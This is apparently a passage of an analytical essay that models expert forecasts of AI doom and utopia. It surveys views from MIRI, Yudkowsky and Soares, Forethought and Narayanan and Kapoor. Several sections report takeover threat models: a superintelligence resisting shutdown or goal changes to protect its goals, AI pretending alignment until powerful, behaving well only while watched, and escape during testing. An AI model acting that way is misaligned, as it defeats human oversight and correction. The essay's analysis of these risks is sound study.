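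Popular discussion often leaves out magnitude. According to *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, people on LessWrong tend to reduce a forecast to two numbers, P(doom) and "timelines" (how long until AGI). In the standard story, every outcome of AGI is extreme, so e is 100% and doesn't need to be stated. The essay instead predicts gradual change and compromises among many groups, which implies a lower e. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also disputes that futures divide neatly into the very good and the nearly worthless. Anyone who shares these doubts can't work out P(utopia) from P(doom) and a date alone.

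### When fear and hope rise together across a group

Ruth and Omar had the same b, but real people also disagree about b, and a person with a higher b has more fear and less hope. Whether fear and hope rise together across a group depends on which its members disagree about more, the premise or b.

Statisticians measure this with covariance. It is positive if people who are above average on one quantity tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below average on it. Suppose that people's values of s and b are independent, so that knowing how likely someone thinks an extreme outcome is tells you nothing about how they would divide it. Let m be the average value of b in the group and v its variance, which measures how widely the values spread. Then:

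Cov(P(doom), P(utopia)) = m(1 − m) × Var(s) − v × E[s²]

Var(s) is the variance of s, and E[s²] is the average of its square. To derive the formula, start from the definition of covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

E[s² × b(1 − b)] − E[s × b] × E[s × (1 − b)]

Because s and b are independent, we can average them separately, and the average of b(1 − b) is m(1 − m) − v. Substituting this and collecting terms gives the result.

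The term before the minus sign grows when people disagree about whether the outcome will be extreme, which moves their probabilities of catastrophe and utopia in the same direction. Disagreement about which extreme to expect increases the term after the minus sign and moves the two probabilities in opposite directions.

The table shows two imaginary groups of four people. Members of the mixed group disagree widely about s but only a little about b. Members of the convinced group all think an extreme outcome is likely but disagree widely about which kind.

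| Group | s | b | P(doom) | P(utopia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| Mixed | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |
| Mixed | 80% | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| Mixed | 80% | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| Convinced | 70% | 10% | 7% | 63% |
| Convinced | 70% | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Convinced | 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Convinced | 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% |

For the mixed group, m is 0.3, v is 0.01, Var(s) is 0.1225 and E[s²] is 0.325:

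0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1225 − 0.01 × 0.325 = +0.022

For the convinced group, m is 0.5, v is 0.16, Var(s) is 0.01 and E[s²] is 0.65:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.16 × 0.65 = −0.102

In the mixed group, people who fear AI most are also fairly hopeful about it, and those who fear it least have little hope. In the convinced group, the more people fear AI, the less hope they have, with a correlation of about −0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1.

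This helps explain why people who fear doom and people who hope for utopia can look like both rivals and allies. Among people who all expect superintelligence soon, the main disagreement left is over b, and the two sides have little in common. An outsider who doubts the whole idea sees two camps that both consider extreme outcomes far more likely than the outsider does. The sign of the covariance can therefore depend on whom a survey includes. A sample of AI company staff might show a negative relationship and a sample of the public a positive one, even if everyone reasons in the same way.

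The formula depends on s and b being independent, but they may not be. If transformative AI comes sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, and a more powerful system may be harder to control. People who accept the shared premise might therefore also have a higher b. Suppose one person has an s of 20% and a b of 10%, which gives a 2% chance of doom and an 18% chance of utopia. Another has an s of 80% and a b of 80%, which gives a 64% chance of doom and a 16% chance of utopia. The second person accepts the premise much more strongly but gives utopia a slightly lower probability.

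The four groups of experts that Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 show how much differences in b can matter. The groups' average total for the two extremes ranged from 28% to 52%, and the bad extreme's share of that total ranged from about 16% to 51%. Across the four groups, the covariance between the average probabilities of the good and bad extremes is slightly negative, mainly because the Greek AI association gave the highest probability to the good extreme and the lowest to the bad. A larger s therefore need not come with higher probabilities for both extremes, though the averages don't show how individuals within each group differed.

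### One person's two numbers

Once a person has settled on a value for s, as Ruth has with 72%, every percentage point they add to doom or utopia has to come from the other. Whatever the value of s, someone who gives doom a 95% chance can give utopia at most 5%. The argument therefore cannot explain how anyone could be nearly certain of doom and also think utopia likely.

New information can affect s, b or both. Suppose that Lena starts with a t of 50%, an e of 50% and a b of 30%, and then reads some news:

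| What Lena learns | t | b | P(doom) | P(utopia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| AI is advancing faster than she thought | 80% | 30% | 12% | 28% |
| AI is harder to control than she thought | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Both | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

News of faster AI progress and news that AI is harder to control raise her P(doom) by almost the same amount, but the first makes her more hopeful and the second less. A rise in P(doom) alone therefore doesn't show which kind of news a person has received. When I. J. Good changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, he revised b, so his fear rose and his hope fell.

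A high s does not by itself give anyone two sizable credences. If Ruth were certain that powerful AI would kill everyone, her b would be 100% and she would give utopia no chance at all. She needs some doubt about b as well. How much doubt depends on s, because the smaller of the two credences can never be more than half the total:

- If s is 72%, both credences are at least 10% for any b between about 14% and 86%.
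- If s is 25%, b has to lie between 40% and 60%.
- If s is below 20%, no value of b will do.

So the shared premise makes room for two large numbers, and uncertainty about how things will go fills it.

Suppose Ruth does not know whether controlling superintelligent AI is easy or hard. If it is easy, she thinks 10% of extreme outcomes would be bad, and if it is hard, 90%. If she considers the two possibilities equally likely, her overall b is 50%, and with an s of 72% she gives doom and utopia 36% each. Although these probabilities are equal, she thinks one outcome is already much more likely than the other and doesn't know which. AI researchers may be in a similar position. Grace and colleagues take the wide spread of their respondents' estimates as a sign that no strong evidence, understood by all experts, makes catastrophe either certain or implausible.

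### Why existing surveys cannot test the role of imminence

Grace and colleagues found that 64% of researchers gave some weight to both extremes, but this can't show that people hold both expectations because they think powerful AI is coming soon. The survey's assumption that the AI will exist sets t at 100% for everybody. A researcher who expects such machines next year and one who expects them in 300 years answer the same question and can divide their probability in the same way. The two-sided answers reflect beliefs about magnitude and about b.

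To get a dated forecast from such answers, we have to multiply them by t. The researchers gave such machines a 50% chance by 2047, so for that year the average answers for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes (23% and 9%) become 11.5% and 4.5%. This is only a rough illustration, since it treats people's views about timing and outcomes as unrelated.

It is also sensitive to wording. When the survey asked other respondents about the automation of all occupations, a very similar milestone, the date for a 50% chance was 2116 instead of 2047. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Respondents who estimated probabilities for fixed years also put the 50% chance 34 years away, while those who estimated years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Changing t changes the dated chances of both extremes by the same factor. A researcher could therefore seem more fearful and more hopeful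 only because a question about dates was phrased differently.

A direct test would be to ask the same people for t, e and b separately, with one deadline for all three, and then ask them again a year or two later. If imminence drives the pattern, people whose t rose while their e and b stayed the same should be both more afraid and more hopeful about AI arriving by that deadline.

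## The case that powerful AI ends very well or very badly

A person can expect transformative AI soon and still think its effects will be moderate. To give doom or utopia a high probability, they also need a reason to expect an extreme outcome, which has probability e in the formulas above. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a common belief among people who expect superintelligence, that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing". On this view, everything depends on whether people manage to align the AI, as in the LessWrong "standard story". MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is wrong, but its supporters have serious arguments about what a superintelligence could do and how hard the result would be to reverse.

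### Small differences in goals

The case starts with how capable a superintelligence would be. MIRI's *The Problem* describes it as at least comparable to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people, which amounts to about 200 years of thinking a week. MIRI accepts that waiting for experiments would slow them down, but expects them to plan carefully and run few tests, as designers of space probes do.

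MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, because a system can finish a long task only if it keeps going when its plans fail. The chess program Stockfish changes tactics when its opponent blocks its plans, but it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. An AI with the same persistence in the real world would treat anything in its way, including people, as an obstacle to its goal.

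A weak system with a slightly wrong goal does slight harm. Video site software that maximizes viewing time instead of enjoyment, for example, wastes some of people's evenings. A superintelligence with a similar goal could do far more harm. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the book's example of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In one version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat all day. In another, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to those. The versions differ by one preference, and the company that made Mink would have trouble distinguishing them in advance, because both would say what the company wanted to hear until they were powerful enough to stop pretending.

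The same reasoning can support hope. A superintelligence that shared people's goals would be just as persistent and inventive in curing disease or ending poverty. People who hold the all-or-nothing view expect few mediocre results because they think a superintelligence would achieve nearly all its goals.

### Why the first to gain control might keep it

Doom and utopia both last, by definition, so anyone making the argument also has to explain why nobody could undo the result. Part of MIRI's answer is that a superintelligence would protect its goals. An AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill will do worse at that if programmers change its goal or switch it off. It therefore has a reason to prevent both, even without an instinct for self-preservation.

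People might also use AI to make their own power permanent. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort experts' views into three groups:

- The dominance doctrine predicts that whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.
- The extinction doctrine predicts that people will lose control of superintelligence, and that this will probably lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment.
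- The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will do much of the work people do now without overturning the existing economic and political order.

People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its makers can control it. Those who expect dominance think AI will take over AI research, so the leader will pull further ahead until it can easily disable its rivals' defenses and shut down every other AI program. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a route to dominance that needs no attack. The first country or company to collect resources in space might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and outgrow the rest.

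A head start doesn't automatically widen. Suppose two companies' systems each become ten times more capable every year, and one company is six months ahead. Its systems will always be about three times as capable as its rival's. The ratio grows only if better AI speeds up the leader's research and the rival can't copy the leader's methods or steal its models. The dominance doctrine depends on both conditions.

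When he was still trying to build superintelligence, Yudkowsky saw the same concentration of power as an opportunity. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's existential risks, his "default scenario" gave the first self-improving AI "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The important question was how far a friendly AI would choose to use that power.

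Human control of a superintelligence wouldn't guarantee utopia either. Amadori and colleagues point out that anyone who controlled such a system could ignore elections and courts, and that an engineer or hacker might seize it through a back door. If a small group then ruled forever, most people would be permanently disempowered. That would count as doom only if "caused by AI" includes people using AI as a tool, but it would certainly not be utopia. P(utopia) should therefore be lower than the chance that someone keeps superintelligence under control.

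### The same abilities bring benefits and dangers

The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that as people understand the world better, they gain more power both to improve it and to damage it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers could lead to much longer healthy lives and give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. It could also lead to new bioweapons and swarms of armed drones. To show how disruptive rapid progress could be, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with people thinking no faster than they did. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. People get penicillin and computers sooner, but the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting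 the Manhattan Project, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

MIRI thinks developers could not keep an AI's useful abilities while removing the dangerous ones, because the same internal machinery produces both. It writes that what looks like "power-seeking" in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another. Burying a superintelligence underground with no connection to the outside world would make it harmless, but also useless. This argument links the two extreme outcomes, because giving an AI enough access to transform medicine or the economy also gives it the means to do enormous harm.

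Benefits that need less general systems are less closely tied to the risk of catastrophe. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins can help develop drugs without being able to run a company or an army. It is uncertain how much of a utopian outcome people could get from such tools, but anyone who thinks they could get most of it has less reason to believe that utopia requires risking catastrophe.

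### Whether a halfway result would last

Suppose the first attempt goes fairly well, so that AI systems do what their owners ask and people remain in charge. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that competition would undermine this arrangement. He expects companies and countries that hand decisions to AI to beat those that don't, which would put pressure on everyone to hand over more. To stay in charge, people would have to agree on a way to restrain that competition, which he thinks would be very hard. Alexander describes a milder version, in which humanity gradually fades into the background as kings and nobles did.

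How strongly this supports an extreme outcome depends on how fast a halfway world would break down. If it had a 2% chance each year of tipping into doom or utopia, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 2% chance of lasting 200. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the world would still be unstable, but it would have an 82% chance of lasting 200 years, and several generations would probably pass before either extreme. Mowshowitz gives reasons to expect instability but doesn't estimate the rate.

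### The Technological Richter Scale

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey used the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver set out in his 2024 book *On the Edge* and named after the scale for earthquakes. Each level represents about ten times as much impact as the one below, and inventions reach it about a tenth as often. A half-formed thought in the shower is at the bottom of the scale, and Post-it notes barely reach level 6.

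Silver also charted how good or bad AI might be at each level from 7 to 10. The possible outcomes spread further apart as the level rises, and at level 10 they are either very good or very bad, with even odds. Mowshowitz discusses each level and gives his own estimates.

| Level | Silver's description | Examples | Mowshowitz on AI that reaches this level and no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of its decade | Credit cards, social media | At least 90% likely to be substantially good or better |
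| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | At least 70% likely to be extraordinarily good |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Silver's estimates seem reasonable, but AI is unlikely to stop here |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species | More likely to be bad than good |

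Mowshowitz is more hopeful than Silver about AI at levels 7 and 8 and more worried about level 10. In every scenario he imagines where people survive a level-10 AI, something goes much better than he expects, and usually several things do. Much of his remaining hope comes from the possibility that he is wrong about the whole subject. In the terms used here, his b rises with the power of AI, so learning that AI will be more powerful than he thought would add to his fear and might reduce his hope.

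Silver's even odds are a judgment, since nobody has observed AI at level 10. The split between very good and very bad also depends partly on his definition, which counts AI taking control of the planet from humans as a 10. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* defines level-10 AI by what it can do. It would have to match people at almost everything, including judgment and taste, and be accompanied by robots nearly as good at physical work and by major advances in materials and manufacturing. An AI could meet that standard without taking control of anything, so this definition leaves open how good or bad the result would be.

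Mowshowitz also thinks that optimists and pessimists talk past each other because most serious arguments for AI turning out well are really arguments that it won't reach level 10. Someone who says that AI will be wonderful may be imagining another internet. The political journalist Yglesias (2024) similarly writes in *What the AI debate is really about* that most so-called optimists are "superintelligence skeptics" who see AI as the latest product of Silicon Valley's hype cycle and happen to like that cycle.

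Amadori and colleagues' classification partly supports this. They place the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent enthusiast, in the replacement doctrine and note that he compares AI to electricity and microchips, which would put it at about level 8. They also place Altman and Amodei there because of essays in which AI automates most jobs and speeds up science but leaves the world order intact. But Altman and Amodei have also warned of catastrophe, and Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines.

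The 2023 survey of AI researchers is harder to reconcile with the theory. Respondents on average thought an extremely good outcome more likely than an extremely bad one, even assuming machines that outperform people at everything. Some of them evidently expect very powerful AI to go very well, unless they thought even such machines would fall short of level 10.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: doom if anyone builds it soon

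People who agree that powerful AI is coming soon and will have enormous effects can still disagree completely about whether to expect catastrophe or utopia. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lays out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. Engineers don't write a modern AI's behavior line by line. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell what its goals are by inspecting those numbers. Training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wants things, but these may not be the things its makers intended. Similarly, evolution favored people who survived and had children,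 but it produced people who crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would also end up with strange goals, and that keeping people alive would rarely be the best way to achieve them.

MIRI argues that people would be in a powerful AI's way because they use energy and materials it could use for something else, and because they might build a rival superintelligence. Even an AI that didn't see people as a threat could make the planet uninhabitable with the waste heat from its factories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humans and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. They also think people would get only one attempt at alignment, because tests on an AI too weak to take over can't establish what it would do once it was strong enough.

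MIRI argues that if most of the goals an AI could have would be fatal to people, not knowing which one it will have is a reason for pessimism. It compares assuming even odds to saying that you have a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

They don't think superintelligence must always be fatal. MIRI wants a worldwide halt until researchers know how to align it, which it says could take several generations. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence at some point. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't anti-technology and list technologies they support, including nuclear energy. Their b is close to 100% if superintelligence is built soon, and lower if it is built much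 later by people who understand it.

Critics who take the danger seriously still question the near-certainty of catastrophe. Kraus argues that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, because no engineer could pause evolution, run tests and change the design. He also suggests that people could use AI to help solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI clever enough to find the solution would be too dangerous to trust. Their reply depends on a sharp break between systems that are safe to study and systems that can kill everyone, and Kraus doesn't think they justify that assumption.

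The magazine editor Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that near-certain doom depends on a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman ability, an assumption the book hardly defends. If progress is more gradual, she writes, researchers will get more than one try. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Even people who are worried about AI disagree widely about how fast takeoff will be. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap between AGI and a very powerful superintelligence will be under two years.

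### Those who give both outcomes real weight

Alexander describes most people in AI safety, including himself, as uncertain. They think AI will probably be exciting and transformative, with perhaps a 5%, 15% or 30% chance of turning against humanity. They are hopeful largely because they expect AI to develop gradually. Collier reports that many researchers foresee several competing AI systems becoming more capable over years, which would give people chances to catch and correct dangerous behavior. They still take the danger seriously because companies are trying to build systems with long-term plans and nobody knows whether the corrections would keep working.

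Mowshowitz is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares. In his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that he would add "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees, which leaves only a little room for utopia.

For others, the answer depends mainly on what people do next. The futurist who writes dw2blog expects reckless development to end in catastrophe but thinks a much better future is possible. He considers a global pause on new frontier models the only reliable way to reach it. Someone with this view might put b at 90% if development continues and 20% if it pauses. Their overall b then depends on a political forecast of how likely a pause is.

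### Accelerationists and Kurzweil

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, but their reasons differ, and some of them don't expect a utopian outcome as defined here.

Andreessen is among those who see AI as a powerful but controllable technology. Mowshowitz says Andreessen argues that AI is "just math", and replies that the universe and the people in it are math too. Andreessen also expects automation to make existing goods so cheap that demand for new ones creates new kinds of work. Someone who agrees with him has a low e and may also have a low b.

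Some accelerationists welcome the idea of AI replacing humanity. They may believe that AI systems would have value of their own or would carry human knowledge and values forward. Yglesias thinks only a handful of people hold such views, whereas Mowshowitz says "a lot of people" do. He adds that Musk helped create OpenAI partly out of fear that such people would build AGI first. These accelerationists might predict the same events as Yudkowsky and Soares but call them a success. In a survey that asked only about "good" and "bad" outcomes, their answers would look like optimism about human survival.

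Other arguments for a low b concern how AI would behave. Alignment might be easy or happen by default. Collier notes that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, so their goals may be less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Another argument on Mowshowitz's list is that a superintelligence might let people flourish because doing so would take so few of its resources. MIRI responds to such arguments that a system can pass an ethics test, or behave well while people are watching, without caring about people.

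Kurzweil expects AI to have enormous effects. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claims that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" than 100, because technological change is exponential. That argument applies to weapons as much as to medicine, so his optimism needs a further reason. He believes that people will merge with AI and extend their own minds, which would leave no separate species of machine to overpower them. His b therefore depends on whether the merger happens before an independent superintelligence appears, and faster progress in AI doesn't guarantee that it will.

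### All or nothing, or just a wider range?

Greater power makes larger effects possible in both directions, but moderate effects remain possible too. A simple model helps to separate an all-or-nothing future from one that is merely very uncertain. Let c be how powerful AI is, and let a be how well people's use of it turns out, with zero as neutral and negative values as harmful:

outcome = c × a

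Suppose *a* follows a bell curve centered on zero, with about two-thirds of its values between −1 and 1, and that any outcome above 10 or below −10 counts as extreme.

| Power of AI (c) | Chance of an extreme outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 100 | 92% |

In this model, good outcomes shade gradually into bad ones, and a range of outcomes near zero is always more likely than an equally wide range further out. The chance of an extreme outcome still climbs to 92%, because the range of outcomes widens while the cutoffs for "extreme" stay fixed. People who expect doom or utopia can therefore give up the all-or-nothing view and keep a high e.

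They do need two other assumptions. One is that a varies as much for powerful AI as for weak AI. If laws and safety measures halved the spread of a each time AI's power doubled, the chance of an extreme outcome would never rise. The other is that large effects last. If a very large effect has a 92% chance of happening but only a 50% chance of becoming permanent, the chance of doom or utopia is 46%. Much of the case for a high e therefore depends on the claim that whoever or whatever first gains control will keep it.

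MacAskill and Moorhouse give another argument against the all-or-nothing view. They argue that alignment is one of many challenges that could determine how well the future goes. People could align superintelligence and still face a takeover by whoever controls it, destructive new weapons, or disputes about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. An aligned superintelligence could help with some of these challenges, but some would arrive before it did. Others might need agreements that are possible only while no one yet knows who will end up in the strongest position.

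If five such challenges each had an independent 80% chance of going well, the chance of all five going well would be only 33%. Many of the remaining futures would be disappointing but not catastrophic. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving future is only 10% as good as it could be. Such a future might still be much richer than the present. Another Forethought essay recommends deliberately aiming for a middle outcome called "viatopia", a society that hasn't settled on a final destination but has the wisdom and flexibility to steer toward a good one.

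These objections lower the chance of utopia more than the chance of doom, because a single failure could cause extinction, while a lasting utopia may require success at every stage. Someone who expects either doom or utopia and gives doom a 30% chance has to give utopia 70%. If they come to think that aligned superintelligence has only a 50% chance of leading to utopia, and would otherwise lead to a middle outcome, their P(utopia) falls to 35% and their P(doom) stays at 30%.

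## The case against both expectations

Critics who reject both doom and utopia tend to make two arguments, often together. The first is a forecast that AI will change the world too slowly or too partially to bring about either extreme. The second is that people believe in the extremes because of science fiction, commercial interests or something like a religion. Events can show whether the forecast is right, but the second argument needs a different kind of test, because it could be entirely correct whether or not powerful AI is coming.

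### AI as normal technology

The best-known rival forecast is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. Commentators have since treated the two as opposites.

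Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the industrial revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics." A normal technology can also cause harm. The journalist Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that past technologies normally brought financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an unsafe early period before regulators caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that AI will be transformative in the sense used here, but they deny that the change will come as a sudden shock or that AI will escape human control.

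*AI as Normal Technology* bases its forecast on the gap between what an AI method can do and what people do with it. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan divided the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models, the AI behind chatbots | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
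| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and habits change | Extreme personalization | Reorganization, regulation and custom |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. A language model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay published in the newsletter Second Thoughts, repeats the essay's example of a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its maker, the health software company Epic, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

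People can have access to a product without using it well. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but they still have to work out what it is good for, and their employers may have to reorganize around it. Similarly, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines.

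The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers need to see how their products fail. AlphaZero needed only about three hours of self-play to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could find the software's mistakes only on real roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, written with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says that developers have to wait for the data and that people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has bugs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn most kinds of work the way it learned to drive.

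A made-up example shows why they worry little about the pace of research. Suppose a technology takes one year to invent, three to turn into products, six for firms to adopt and 15 for organizations and laws to adapt to, or 25 years in all. If AI made invention and product design instantaneous, the process would still take 21 years. They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They think most obstacles lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

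### The error they see in both visions

Narayanan and Kapoor think people with utopian and dystopian visions of AI both mistakenly treat it as "akin to a separate species". Both groups imagine an autonomous, possibly superintelligent being, but disagree about whether it will rescue humanity or destroy it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

They doubt, first, that superintelligence would be very useful. In chess, computing power lets machines play far better than people, but they think few important tasks are like that. An election result depends partly on chance, so even a superintelligence could not predict it much better than a trained team with simple software. They forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform such teams at predicting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

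However, AI might not need superhuman insight to have enormous effects. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could provide millions of thinkers of Nobel Prize caliber, or that a company could copy its best engineers a million times. Numbers and speed could matter more than brilliance if many problems mainly need more hours of good thinking. But if progress depends on experiments, the extra thinkers would spend most of their time waiting for them.

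Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People today have nearly the same genes as their distant ancestors, but control their environment far more because of their tools, knowledge and institutions. People could therefore limit an intelligent AI's power by controlling its access to these. Possible methods include narrow permissions, constant monitoring, automatic shutoffs and simpler AI systems that watch the complex ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will favor such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. But people used their intelligence to invent those tools and institutions. An AI that could quickly invent new ones might gain power too, unless the controls worked from the start.

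Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their arguments about slow adoption and about control are largely independent, so a person can accept one without the other. Slow adoption counts more strongly against utopia than against doom, because a cure reaches everyone only after trials, manufacturing and visits to clinics, whereas a catastrophe might need just one group with an engineered virus, or one system that escaped during testing. To make doom unlikely as well, Narayanan and Kapoor need the claim that control is fairly easy.

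### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Factories had to change to suit the electric motor, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to the workplace as a new employee does, by reading the manual and asking colleagues how things work. *Lab vs. Life* gives this as a likely reply from people who expect rapid change. In the 25-year example, if AI tripled the speed of early adoption and adaptation, the remaining 21 years would shrink to seven.

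AI could also spread quickly even if the average organization is slow to adopt it. Startups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt it first and take business from everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that laws, liability and customers' fears will restrain the fast movers too. They add that in fields such as law and scientific research, competition can cancel out the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, neither is better off and the court has more to read.

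The reply is probably stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Software that adapts to an office could spread quickly, since much of what it needs is already on a computer. Drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and power stations and houses have to wait for permits and for concrete to set. A utopian outcome includes health and material abundance, so it depends heavily on these slower kinds of work.

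Other critics accept that change will be gradual but deny that this makes AI normal. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer continuity with past technologies from gradual effects, because the effects may be gradual only "at first". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but that it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. Even if AI took 40 years to reach that point, spreading as slowly as electricity, its effect would be very different. In the formulas, slow change lowers t for a near deadline but does not necessarily lower e. It might lower b, since people would have longer to find and fix problems.

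What counts as slow has also changed. *Lab vs. Life* notes that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered powerful AI within decades a fast forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, a more cautious AI researcher, gave it about 20%, but his median date for full automation was 2040. Someone can doubt that superintelligence is imminent and still accept the shared premise for the next 15 years.

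### What a "median outcome" leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as "the median outcome" and did not try to put probabilities on it. That description leaves more room for extremes than it may seem to. The median is the middle item when outcomes are put in order, so it depends on the order chosen. Suppose a forecaster gives doom 30%, a moderate outcome 30% and utopia 40%. If the ranking runs from worst to best, the median is a moderate outcome, even though the extremes total 70%. If the ranking instead runs from least to most extreme, the median is a moderate outcome only if doom and utopia together have less than 50%.

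Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about how large and how fast AI's effects will be, so they probably mean the ranking by extremity. That would put their s below 50%. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so their real figure may be far lower, but readers have to guess.

Their forecast also extends only to a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after it. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile. This is a reason to lower the estimated chance of doom or utopia by 2050, but a much weaker reason to doubt that either will ever happen.

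Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. At the time, they thought AI researchers were nowhere close. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He said people should take that prospect seriously, though he was not "particularly losing sleep over it" and did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of self-improvement by 2028.

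If they are wrong, Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be "wrong wholesale" instead of slightly wrong. That has a surprising consequence for anyone who finds them convincing but not certain. Suppose Nadia is 70% confident that AI is normal technology, in which case she gives the extremes a combined 2%. She gives the superintelligence view the other 30%, and if it is right she gives the extremes 80%. Her overall s is:

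0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.254

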